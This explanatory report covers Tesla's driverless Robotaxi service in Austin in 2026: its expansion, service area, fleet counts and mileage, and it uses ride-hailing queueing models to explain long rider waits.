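# Tesla's driverless robotaxi service across the Austin metro area, June 2026

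## What Tesla announced in June 2026 and how the service got there

Tesla runs a ride-hailing service called Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, and a growing number of other American cities. Passengers book through a phone app, and software drives the car. For the service's first seven months, every car also carried a Tesla employee who could step in if the software went wrong, and most cars still did for months afterward. On Wednesday 3 June 2026, nineteen days before the service's first anniversary, Tesla wrote on Robotaxi's official X account: "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area." Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean that no employee rides in the car.

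Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's work on AI, posted much the same thing at 10:59 that morning, Austin time: "Unsupervised Robotaxi now available in the greater Austin area." The quotation comes from Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Zone in Austin More Than Doubles in Size* (2026), published on the news page of a Tesla accessories shop. Basenor is careless elsewhere, placing the first rides without an employee "weeks" before June when they had begun in January, but *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026), from the Tesla news site Tesla North, reported the same confirmation.

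Covering the announcement for Reuters, Babu also reported in *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* that riders sometimes waited more than half an hour, and that Austin officials put the number of Teslas in the city at roughly 50, compared with more than 250 Waymo cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is Tesla's main rival in Austin. It has carried passengers without a driver since late 2018, starting in the Phoenix area, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026).

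Babu also noted that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in May that he expected cars with no employee on board to become more widespread in the United States later in the year. By November 2026 Tesla ran these cars in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and by early December it had far more cars registered in Texas than in June.

### The vocabulary

A robotaxi is any car that carries paying passengers without a human driver, while Robotaxi, capitalized, is Tesla's service. A safety monitor is an employee who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. Reports differ on where the monitor sits. At the launch in 2025, monitors sat in the front passenger seat. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service to the entire Austin Metro Area* still places them there in June 2026, but Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026)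 reports that most of the Austin cars had someone behind the wheel that April. Both reports may be right if they describe different rides.

The Texas Tribune (2026) explains "unsupervised" as driving without a safety driver aboard, so people outside the car may still be watching or helping it. In March 2026, when only a handful of the Austin cars ran without monitors aboard, Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised 'Robotaxi' area in Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla still supervised those few remotely.

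The robotaxis run a dedicated version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which Tesla brands "Unsupervised". Car owners can buy "FSD Supervised", a driver-assistance system that needs a driver who watches the road. According to the Tesla news site TeslaMagz, Elluswamy, who is in charge of the software, has called the difference between the two modes mainly legal. His description is slightly at odds with the robotaxis having their own version.

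Engineers describe the same difference with a scale from 0 to 5, which the engineering body SAE International maintains. Two grades matter for Tesla. At Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is still the driver, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and "must constantly supervise", as SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) puts it. FSD in a customer's car is a Level 2 system. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task; SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) draws the line there. What marks out Level 4 is the absence of a human safety net: within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, the system must do all the driving even if a human fails to respond when it asks for help. (The trade publication behind Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reprints the wording.)

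A car that carries a passenger with nobody in the front seats is supposed to work at SAE Level 4, since no one on board has the job of responding. A robotaxi with a monitor in the passenger seat is harder to classify because SAE's chart describes the duties of the human in the driver's seat, which was empty in the first Austin robotaxis.

### How a ride works

A rider downloads the Robotaxi app and signs in with a Tesla account. The app shows a map of the area where Tesla accepts rides (engineers call its boundary a geofence). The rider enters a destination inside that area, sees an estimated fare and wait, and confirms. *Robotaxi*, Tesla's page for riders, describes these steps and the next few.

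The app notifies the rider when a car is on its way and again when it is near. The rider checks the licence plate against the one in the app, gets in, closes the door and fastens the seatbelt. The car does not move until the rider taps "Start Ride". Tesla holds the car at the pickup point for seven minutes, after which it may cancel the ride. The wait was five minutes in December 2025, when Tesla published *How to Use Robotaxi*.

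During the trip, the rider can follow the route on the phone or the car's touchscreen, adjust the seat, temperature and music, call support, and ask the car to pull over or stop. In its June 2026 description of the app, Tesla also lists changing the drop-off point during the ride. However, one reviewer in Apple's app store who had left something at home reported being unable to add a stop or change the destination. At the end, the rider gets out and closes the doors, and the app prompts for feedback.

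In the first months, riders proved their identity to the monitor, an employee in the front seat, before pressing the start button, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. Engadget also assumed that the monitor could help faster than a call to support if anything went wrong. Now that the monitor is gone, riders who need help have to call support.

All the cars in June 2026 were Model Ys, Tesla's ordinary SUV, with a steering wheel and pedals. The Cybercab, a two-seater with neither, joined the paid service in Austin on 3 September 2026. A stop button on its ceiling, between the dome lights, makes the car pull over at once, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. The interior section of Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* reserves the button for emergencies.

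It is not entirely clear who could book a ride in June 2026. Tesla North wrote on the day of the announcement that access was still by invitation only. That had been true in December 2025, when Tesla said so in its instructions. But Axios reported in April that anyone with the app inside the Houston service area could hail a ride, and a week after the June announcement Tesla required only a Tesla account from new app users. Tesla North was probably repeating a rule that no longer applied.

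On launch day in 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Seth Goldstein, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, who said the service would be a success once anyone in Austin could download the app and use a robotaxi. Goldstein did not expect that before 2028. The app became available to everyone sooner than that, but downloading it did not guarantee a ride.

### From invited riders to empty front seats

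Musk had been promising robotaxis for years. At a 2019 event, he forecast a million of them on the road by 2020. According to Electrek, that deadline passed with no Tesla in commercial driverless service.

Tesla opened the service on 22 June 2025 without a launch event. It picked the first riders from among friendly retail investors and social media influencers, who streamed their trips live. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* (2025) reports that trips cost a flat $4.20 and were available from 6 a.m. to midnight in a narrow part of Austin, with no rides to the airport and possibly none in bad weather. Tesla used only 10 to 20 cars, each with a human monitor in the front passenger seat. Most of the videos showed uneventful trips, but in one, a rider pressed the button that asks the car to pull over, and it instead stopped briefly in the middle of the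 road before driving on.

Tesla enlarged the service area four times over the next four months, once in July, twice in August and once in late October. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) takes that count from the Tesla news site Teslarati. The monitors stayed in the cars throughout. Musk had said repeatedly during 2025 that rides without them would begin by the end of the year. News came in December that Tesla had started testing cars with nobody inside.

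The first passengers rode without a monitor in the car on 22 January 2026, three weeks past Musk's deadline. Musk announced drives "with no safety monitor in the car", but a rider's video showed Tesla staff following in a second vehicle. The Drive (2026) concluded that Musk had been "quite literal", because Tesla had moved the monitors from the robotaxis to chase cars behind them. The change was real in that no one on board could grab the wheel, but Tesla was not yet letting the cars drive unaccompanied.

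The change also applied to only part of the fleet. In a post, Elluswamy described the plan as "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in" with the cars that had monitors, and said the ratio would rise over time. InsideEVs took the same post as confirmation that the rides were open to the public. The ratio rose slowly. At the end of March, Electrek found that Tesla had enlarged the zone for cars without monitors, though it still covered only part of the service area. Electrek also found that remote monitoring appeared to have replaced the chase cars.

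On Saturday 18 April Tesla announced service in Dallas and Houston. Both services started in small areas, and Houston's was in the northwest suburbs, far from downtown. Joann Muller, a transportation reporter at Axios, called the rollout "pretty conservative" and noted that Tesla was due to report its quarterly results four days later. At the time, only about a dozen of the cars in Austin were running without a monitor.

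### What changed on 3 June

Before Wednesday, 3 June, anyone with access to the app could request a Tesla anywhere in the Austin service area, but Tesla let cars drive without a monitor only in a smaller zone. Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* describes that zone as a small part of South Austin. A rider on the north side, for example, would have a Tesla employee in the car. That Wednesday, Tesla began allowing cars with empty front seats to make trips anywhere in the service area.

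The sources agree on that, but they differ on whether the outer boundary of the service area moved the same day. Electrek reports that the service was already available throughout Austin and that the change concerned only the cars without monitors. Quartz reports the same but cites Electrek, so it is not independent confirmation. Teslarati, in a passage quoted by CleanTechnica, describes 3 June as the fifth expansion of the service area itself, which had not changed since 26 October and now more than doubled.

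Basenor's account suggests how both could be right. That morning, it reported that the zone for cars without monitors had grown to about 245 square miles, roughly the area the whole service had covered since the autumn. Its updates later that day put the zone's boundary further out. If so, Tesla expanded the zone to the service's old boundary and then into the suburbs within a few hours. This reconstruction relies on a source that gets other things wrong, but it fits the places other reports name as newly open: the suburbs of Pflugerville and Manor, and Interstate 35, the motorway through the middle of Austin. Teslarati also lists the airport, which Tesla had ruled out a year before.

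Tesla's announcement did not say how many cars were in the service. Quartz reported about 20 cars without monitors, citing Robotaxi Tracker by way of Electrek, and about 50 Teslas of any kind, citing city officials. Tesla had registered 42 cars with the state for all of Texas, according to registrations that became public six days before the announcement and were reported in Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

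The phrase "Austin Metro area" also did not set a boundary for riders, who have to go by the map in the app. Federal statisticians use a similar phrase for five whole counties, much of them farmland and small towns. Tesla Oracle gave a figure of more than 4,000 square miles, which is about the size of those counties and appears to be based on the phrase rather than the map.

The post was also ambiguous about whether a car without a monitor might now turn up anywhere in the area, or every car in the area now ran without one. Many readers probably took it the second way, but in June the first was correct. Tesla Oracle, which covered the announcement with some enthusiasm, reported that Tesla was still running both kinds of car in Austin.

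It is less clear when the last monitors left the cars. On 22 June, the anniversary of the launch, Sawyer Merritt posted that the Austin fleet was now unsupervised, and Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) reported it as fact. Merritt owns Tesla stock and was one of the riders who praised the service on its first day. On 20 August, Engadget still treated the change as recent and not quite certain in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

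## The area covered and the number of cars

### What "the entire Austin Metro area" meant on the map

On 3 June 2026, Tesla's cars without monitors could drive in about 250 square miles of the Austin area. Published figures range from 245 to more than 4,000 square miles.

Tesla Oracle wrote that the app's map displayed the whole metropolitan area, which is 4,285.7 square miles. The service can't have covered that much in June, because Tesla didn't extend it to Round Rock and Cedar Park, suburbs north of the city, until early December, as Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

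Many of the smaller figures come from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website that follows Tesla's cars and service areas. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026. The service covered 18 square miles when it began in June 2025 and about 173 by late August, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025). EVMagz put the August figure at 171 and reported that the area now included Gigafactory Texas, Tesla's car plant outside the city. At the time, Waymo covered 90 square miles of Austin, up from 37 before mid-July.

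Growth slowed after October 2025, when the area was roughly 245 square miles. Basenor gives the same figure for the zone that Tesla opened to cars without monitors on 3 June. The area was still only about 272 square miles on 9 November 2026, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi服务拓展至圣安东尼奥，服务区域约275平方英里* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. That article carries a notice that AI wrote it, but *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, also gives 272 square miles for earlier in the year. It puts the area at 443 square miles after an expansion in November and 689 at the start of December.

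These later figures help resolve the disagreement about what changed on 3 June. Teslarati reported that the service area more than doubled that day. Twice 245 square miles is 490, more than Tesla covered even after the November expansion. The zone for cars without monitors, which had been a small part of South Austin, is therefore probably what more than doubled. The outer boundary seems to have moved little, if at all, much as Electrek reported at the time.

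Reports differ on when the service reached Manor, a suburb east of Austin. Teslarati listed it among the places newly open in June, while IT之家 says the November expansion extended the area to Manor. Perhaps the June boundary included only a corner of the suburb, or Tesla reduced its coverage there over the summer.

In November the boundary also reached Lakeway in the west and the TX-45 toll road in the southwest. Nearly all of the 247 square miles that Tesla added in December are in the north, where the service now covers Round Rock and extends to Leander and the edge of Georgetown. The total of 689 square miles is only about 16% of the metropolitan area as statisticians define it, but it is large for one robotaxi service. When Electrek made the comparison in June, Waymo covered about 1,400 square miles across 11 cities.

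It is less clear whether the service area includes Austin's airport. Teslarati included it in its June list, but IT之家 mentioned only suburbs and the toll road when describing the December boundary. In Houston, Tesla left both main airports outside the boundary when it redrew the map in late October.

The cars also will not stop everywhere inside the boundary. McKanna tested this in Houston the day after that redrawing, as Lambert reported in *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (2026). McKanna dropped a pickup pin downtown, well inside the published outline, and the app refused it as unavailable. For another trip, the app proposed a ride of about 40 minutes to go two blocks. McKanna said that robotaxi companies' maps are often "kind of fake" in this way and that Houston's was the worst example so far. Austin has the same problem to some degree. Enthusiasts found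 in the autumn that the app refused rides in parts of the service area, so the figures in square miles are best read as upper limits.

### Counting the cars in May and June

Until the end of May 2026, nobody outside Tesla had an official count of its robotaxis. A new Texas rule then required operators to register their driverless cars with the Department of Motor Vehicles, which publishes the totals. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) notes that every earlier figure had come from Musk or from outside estimates. The press soon also reported the tracker's counts and a number from the city, and no two of the three sources agreed. Dnistran, in *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It's Nowhere Near That*, compared the registry with the tracker and found their figures close.

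| Reported in 2026 | Teslas | What the figure counts | Waymo cars on the same count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 42 | Registered for driverless use in all of Texas | 577 | Bloomberg |
| 29 May | 39 | Without monitors in all of Texas, on Robotaxi Tracker | not given | Dnistran |
| 3 June | about 20 | Without monitors and recently active in Austin, on Robotaxi Tracker | not given | Electrek |
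| 3 June | about 50 | Operating in Austin, according to city officials | more than 250 | Quartz, Reuters |

The figures differ partly because the registry covers the whole state and does not record which city a car works in. Dnistran used the tracker's data to assign roughly 30 of the 42 cars to Austin and six each to Dallas and Houston. Five days later, Electrek used the same tracker and reported three cars in Dallas and six in Houston.

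The counts also treat idle cars differently. A registered car stays on the state's list whether or not it leaves the depot. The tracker's active count includes only cars that gave a ride in the past week, so it omits cars that are under repair or that no contributor noticed. That is probably why Dnistran reported about 30 cars in Austin and Electrek about 20 within the same week.

The city's figure of 50 cars in Austin is harder to reconcile with the registry, which lists fewer than that in all of Texas. The most likely explanation is that officials counted every Tesla in the service, including those that still carried monitors. A car with an employee on board may not have had to be registered as driverless.

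The tracker's numbers are still imprecise. Electrek's article gives the number of active cars as about 20 in most places and "roughly 14" in one, without explaining the difference. It also reports that the fleet peaked at 25 "cumulative" vehicles in April before falling to 20 active ones, and Quartz repeated this as a decline. But a cumulative total includes every car ever seen and cannot fall, so some of the apparent decline comes from comparing two different measures.

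The tracker appears to miss more cars in California, where Tesla's ride-hailing cars have human drivers. Electrek cited a total of 34 active Teslas in all markets, including California, while Dnistran put the number in San Francisco alone at roughly 580. The two may define the fleet differently, but such a large gap suggests that the tracker's active count depends heavily on how many people are reporting.

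By any of these counts, the June fleet was tiny. Twenty cars in 250 square miles is about one for every 12 square miles, which largely explains the waits. Waymo said it had about 300 cars in Austin, and Quartz reported that it had about 3,000 nationwide and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Avride, a smaller company based in Austin, had 317 cars registered in Texas. Of the rivals Quartz listed, only Amazon's Zoox, with 35, had fewer registered cars than Tesla, and it had only recently begun testing in Austin.

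### From 42 registered cars to more than 1,800

According to the tracker data in Dnistran's article, a single car gave all of Tesla's rides without a monitor on 22 January, the first day it offered them, and a month later the driverless fleet had eight cars. In June, Electrek reported that Musk wanted to wait for version 15 of the driving software before adding many more cars, which would have delayed major growth until late 2026 or early 2027.

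By 1 September Tesla had 314 cars on the state's list, more than seven times as many as in late May, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, a web page that copies the state's records. The page labels all 314 as "active vehicles", which means that their registration was current, not that anyone had seen them carrying passengers.

Of those 314 cars, 269 were Model Ys and 45 were Cybercabs. Two days later the Cybercab joined the paid service and accounted for most of the growth from then on. In October Tesla said that more than 300 Cybercabs were in service in Austin. By the end of that month it had registered 573 Cybercabs in Texas.

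Tesla first passed Waymo in the number of cars on the Texas registry on 10 November. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports that Waymo briefly retook the lead and was 15 cars ahead on the afternoon of 17 November, when Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y in a single batch. That left Tesla with 1,507 cars (773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys) and Waymo with 1,321 (874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 of its newer Ojai vans). Waymo's Texas total had more than doubled since May.

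The lead changed hands three times in about a week, so it depends a good deal on when each company files its paperwork. IT之家 also cautions that the registry does not show where a car will operate or whether it has begun carrying passengers.

On 26 November, Tesla registered another 285 Cybercabs, its largest batch so far. That brought the number of Cybercabs in Texas to 1,107. If the number of Model Ys had not changed since 17 November, Tesla then had about 1,840 registered cars in the state, and three in five were Cybercabs.

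Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because the 285 newest cars had been on the list for only three days when the article appeared. Without them, riders had logged 63% of the Cybercabs. The rest may have been parked, in testing or waiting for a service to open. A video from mid-November showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked in a Dallas lot, days before rides in them began there. Others may have been carrying passengers who never reported the ride.

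Kothari cites a Robotaxi Tracker figure of more than 1,300 vehicles for the whole fleet, including Florida, on 2 December. Tesla therefore had far more driverless cars registered in Texas alone in early December than it was known to be using across all cities.

### The other cities

Tesla ran cars without monitors only in Austin until April 2026, when it added Dallas and Houston. Miami followed, then Orlando and Tampa, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla expands robo-taxi service to Orlando and Tampa*. Tesla opened in Fort Worth on 2 November and in San Antonio a week later. It also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but California requires a driver in those cars. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* says the service is concentrated in Texas and Florida because those states have fewer regulatory obstacles.

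The later launches were less cautious than the early ones. Houston's first service area covered only about 24 square miles and stayed that size for six months. On 26 October Tesla enlarged it to 254 square miles, a long, rocket-shaped corridor running down to the city center, presumably in honor of the space center there. IT之家's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026) reports that about 1.2 million people live inside it and that Waymo's Houston area covers 49 square miles. The Waymo figure comes from a map that a user posted on X. McKanna's refused pickup is a reason to treat the comparison with caution.

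Tesla's San Antonio service area was about 275 square miles at launch, slightly more than Austin's at the time, after 17 months of operation. The service area in Dallas was only 31 square miles in late October, but Dallas was Tesla's second-busiest market, with 608,130 miles driven without a monitor by 18 October, compared with about 226,000 in Houston.

From 11 November, the Model Ys in Dallas also ran 24 hours a day without a monitor, according to IT之家. Dallas became the second city with Cybercabs on 19 November, and Tesla has announced that Miami will be the third on 10 December. Tesla also lists Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville as future cities.

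### Miles driven in Austin and nationwide

Driverless miles are a better measure of how much driving the cars do than the number of cars on a list, and Tesla's driverless miles rose quickly over the summer. On 22 July, Tesla put its total since January at more than 380,000, as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). The total more than doubled in the next six weeks, passing one million by 3 September, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*.

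In late October a chart from Robotaxi Tracker circulated on X. It showed that Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending 18 October, compared with a weekly average of about 406,000 for Waymo there. Jason Scharf, who posted the chart, suggested that the battle for Austin might already be over, and Musk replied that it "was never a real contest".

Both numbers come from the companies' own reports but cover different parts of the year, as Lambert explained in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). Tesla publishes its mileage weekly, while Waymo publishes quarterly, about three months after the quarter ends, so the latest Waymo figure in October was an average for April through June. Musk compared Tesla's best week so far, up 30% on the week before, with Waymo's average week in spring.

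The gap between them was about 8%. Waymo's registered fleet in Texas more than doubled between late May and mid-November. If even a small part of that growth reached Austin before October, Waymo may well have been ahead in the week that Musk was celebrating. Still, Tesla had gone from about 20 active cars in the city to roughly matching Waymo's spring mileage in less than five months.

Tesla's cars drove 558,000 driverless miles nationally that week, nearly four-fifths of them in Austin. Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter, about seven times as many. Lambert adds that Waymo drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did across its entire network. Waymo's total since 2020 was 271.3 million miles.

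Tesla's national figures are already out of date. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. IT之家 reports a current rate of about 230,400 miles a day, which works out at 1.6 million a week and is nearly three times the mid-October rate. The gap with Waymo's spring average has narrowed from sevenfold to less than two and a half times, although the periods compared are even further apart than in Musk's comparison.

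Kothari fairly points out that Tesla did not make clear whether the 10 million miles included those driven with a monitor or driver on board. Driverless miles alone could account for the total. If the daily rate climbed steadily from about 80,000 miles in mid-October to 230,400 at the start of December, the cars covered some seven million miles in those 45 days. Adding the million from before September and perhaps two million for the weeks in between gives about 10 million. This works only if the daily rate excludes supervised driving, which is likely but not certain, since the rate continues so smoothly from October's driverless figures.

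The mileage also gives a rough check on the fleet's size. At 1.6 million miles a week, the 1,300 or so cars on Robotaxi Tracker would each average about 1,240 miles, close to the 1,300 that Waymo's 3,000 cars averaged in spring. If Tesla had used all of the roughly 1,840 cars it had registered in Texas, each would have averaged fewer than 900 miles a week, even before counting any cars in Florida. The tracker's count is therefore probably closer than the registry's to the number of Teslas in service.

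## Why riders waited: measurements and arithmetic

### What Reuters measured in April

The best evidence on waits in Austin comes from Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, published on 12 May. For three weeks in April 2026, one reporter checked the wait for a Tesla robotaxi eight times a day, from morning through evening. The wait exceeded 15 minutes about half of the time and was at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks. No car was available on 27% of the checks.

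Eight checks a day for three weeks comes to 168, or 120 if the reporter took weekends off. With so few checks, chance could move the 27% by seven or eight points either way, and probably by more, since one busy afternoon would affect several checks in a row. Reuters also does not say where in the city the reporter was, or whether the long waits include the checks that found no car. If they do, about half of the checks offered a car within 15 minutes, but if Reuters counted them separately, only about a quarter did.

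The reporter finished the survey more than a month before Tesla's announcement of 3 June. It shows that waits were long before the expansion, but it can't show how the expansion affected them. In April the service also included cars with monitors, and a rider might get a car with or without one. In June the website TechDefused set the survey's figures beside a count of about 20 cars without monitors in 245 square miles, as if both described the same service.

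On 3 June, riders in the north gained access to the cars without monitors, which riders in the south then had to share. If the number of cars stayed the same, waits probably fell in the north and rose in the south, so the overall effect on waits isn't obvious.

Smaller samples from around that time agree with the survey. Reporters for the Austin American-Statesman ordered two Teslas and got waits of 29 and 13 minutes, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026). The same article puts the average wait for a Waymo booked through Uber at three to six minutes, or 10 to 15 at peak times. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reported on 11 June that a Bloomberg reporter who tried the Teslas "in recent weeks" had waits of up to 30 minutes. Some of those rides may have come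 after the expansion, but the article does not separate them from earlier ones.

Long waits date back to the service's first day, when some of the invited riders complained of them (Fortune, 2025). Three weeks later, Tesla enlarged the service area with only about 10 cars on the road. One rider, Joe Tegtmeyer, then called for more cars to cut waits that another Fortune (2025) article said "had ballooned". This is only an anecdote, but it is the closest thing to a test of what happens to waits when the service area grows without more cars.

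### How far away the nearest car is

Part of any wait is the time a car takes to reach the rider, which depends on the distance to the nearest idle car. If idle cars are scattered randomly across an area, a short calculation gives the average distance.

Kleywegt and Shao (2021), in *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems*, set it out for ride-hailing in general. Draw a circle with a radius of *s* miles around the rider. Its area is π*s*² square miles. If there are *ρ* idle cars per square mile, the circle contains π*ρs*² of them on average, and the chance that it contains none at all is e^(−π*ρs*²). That is also the chance that the nearest car is more than *s* miles away. Adding up this chance over every distance from zero upward (in other words, integrating it) gives the average distance to the nearest idle car:

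average distance = 1 ÷ (2√*ρ*) = 0.5 × √(area ÷ idle cars)

Specialists call this the square root law. Kleywegt and Shao credit the economist Richard Arnott, who showed in 1996 that the distance varies with the inverse square root of the density of idle cars.

*Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) reports that the rule's error is small even with only a handful of cars. For ten cars in a circular area with the rider at the center, it is about 4%. *Identifying Critical Fleet Sizes Using a Novel Agent-Based Modelling Framework* (2020) uses a cruder method, which gives each idle car its own square patch and takes the average distance between two points in the patch. The average straight-line distance is 0.52 times the side of the square, so the two methods nearly agree.

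If half of the 20 or so cars without monitors in June were idle at some moment, ten cars would be spread over 245 square miles, or 24.5 square miles each. The square root of 24.5 is 4.95, and half of that, about 2.5 miles, is the average distance to the nearest idle car. With the same ten cars spread over 690 square miles, roughly the size of the service area since the start of December, the average distance rises to 4.2 miles.

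Cars follow streets, so they travel farther than the straight-line distance. On a rectangular grid, Kleywegt and Shao's formula gives a distance 1.25 times as long. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, including stops at traffic lights, one of the ten cars would take about nine minutes to reach a rider in the smaller area and 16 minutes in the larger one.

Twenty miles an hour may be too high an estimate. The Tesla that drove a Reuters reporter across Dallas at rush hour took almost 35 minutes to cover about five miles. Human drivers can usually save some time on a long pickup by taking a highway. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a September trip that took 70 minutes instead of the usual ten, which the rider blamed on the car's inability to use highways. At 15 miles an hour, the two pickup times become 12 and 21 minutes.

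The square root also means that extra cars shorten the wait slowly. Tesla needs four times as many idle cars to halve the wait. It needs 2.8 times as many, or 28 instead of ten, to keep the wait constant as the area grows from 245 to 690 square miles. Only idle cars count, because a car carrying a passenger isn't available to the next rider.

With ten idle cars, only about one wait in eight would exceed 15 minutes. For half of waits to be that long, as Reuters found, only three or four of the roughly 50 cars the city counted could be idle at a typical moment. Even then, the formula would put only about 15% of waits at 25 minutes or more, while Reuters found more than 25%. The number of idle cars probably varied a good deal during the day, which would produce more very long waits than a steady number would.

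The formula predicts the gap between Tesla and Waymo more accurately. Waymo had about five times as many cars in Austin. If its service area was still near the 90 square miles of August 2025, its cars were almost 14 times as dense as Tesla's. With the same share of cars idle, its pickups should then have been about 3.7 times as fast. Dividing Tesla's fifteen minutes by 3.7 gives about four minutes, which is within the Statesman's range of three to six. The comparison slightly favors Waymo, because Uber can send a human driver when no Waymo is close.

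### When every car is busy

When the app offered no car at all on a check, the obvious explanation is that every car was already taken. Distance can't explain those checks.

Each trip occupies a car for longer than the ride. If a car takes 15 minutes to reach the rider, five minutes for boarding and drop-off, and 20 minutes for the ride, the trip takes 40 minutes. At that rate, one car can complete at most one and a half trips an hour, and 20 cars can complete at most 30. The 20-minute ride is a guess. On launch day in 2025, a screen in Tesla's control room showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about 4.5 miles a ride, which would take 13 or 14 minutes at 20 miles an hour. But the service area was then a small fraction of its later size, and a larger area allows longer trips.

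Thirty trips an hour for 16 hours comes to 480 a day. Waymo's national figures suggest that 20 well-used cars would provide about the same number, since its 3,000 cars gave some 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 24 a day each. In a city of more than a million people, modest demand would be enough to fill 480 rides a day.

Riders would start to find no cars well before demand reached 30 trips an hour, because requests come in bunches. Telephone engineers use Erlang's loss formula to calculate the share of callers who find every line busy, and the same formula works here if each of 20 cars counts as a line and each trip as a 40-minute call. It gives about 6% of riders finding every car busy at 24 requests an hour, 16% at 30, and 28% at 37 or 38, which is close to the 27% in the Reuters survey. The calculation shows that a small fleet can turn away a quarter of its riders when demand is only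 about 25% above what it can carry. It doesn't estimate demand in April, when the fleet had more than 20 cars.

### The wild goose chase

Long pickup times and a high number of busy cars make each other worse. When few cars are idle, the nearest one is far away. It takes longer to reach the rider, and nobody else can use it during that time. That leaves fewer idle cars for the next request, so the next car comes from even farther away. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023), a paper by researchers at the ride-hailing company Lyft, describes this as a downward spiral. Economists call it a "wild goose chase".

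Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, reduce it to one equation. Every car in service is either idle, driving to a rider or carrying one. It follows that:

rides per hour = (all cars − idle cars) ÷ (pickup time + ride time)

with both times in hours. Fewer idle cars make the top of the fraction larger, because more cars are working. They also make the bottom larger, because pickups take longer. At first the top grows faster and the fleet gives more rides. Beyond a certain point the bottom grows faster, and the fleet gives fewer rides even though more of its cars are on the move.

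The equation below is for 20 cars. It uses pickup times from the square root law, at 20 miles an hour on a street grid, and 25 minutes for boarding, ride and drop-off.

| Idle cars, out of 20 | Pickup in 245 square miles | Rides per hour | Pickup in 690 square miles | Rides per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 min | 17.5 | 16 min | 14.8 |
| 6 | 12 min | 22.7 | 20 min | 18.6 |
| 4 | 15 min | 24.2 | 25 min | 19.3 |
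| 2 | 21 min | 23.6 | 35 min | 18.0 |
| 1 | 29 min | 20.9 | 49 min | 15.3 |

In the smaller area, the 20 cars can provide at most about 24 rides an hour, with three or four cars idle. The simpler calculation gives 30 an hour, but the fleet can't reach that because it would require that no car ever wait for a request. Spread over 690 square miles, the same cars can provide at most 19 rides an hour, and riders wait ten minutes longer.

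Forty cars in 245 square miles could give about 55 rides an hour, well over twice as many as 20 cars, because cars in a larger fleet also have less distance to drive to each pickup. Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that a denser fleet means shorter waits, more requests that end in a ride, and more revenue per car.

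Castillo and colleagues tested the theory on Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. They grouped the data by half-hour and compared periods with similar numbers of drivers. As pickup times lengthened, the number of completed trips rose and then fell, as the equation predicts. By their derivation, the chase begins when idle cars number fewer than a quarter to a half of the cars on their way to riders, with the higher threshold applying where cars are sparse. In the 11.4% of periods when Uber had fewer than half as many idle cars as cars on their way to riders, pickup times and cancellations rose steeply.

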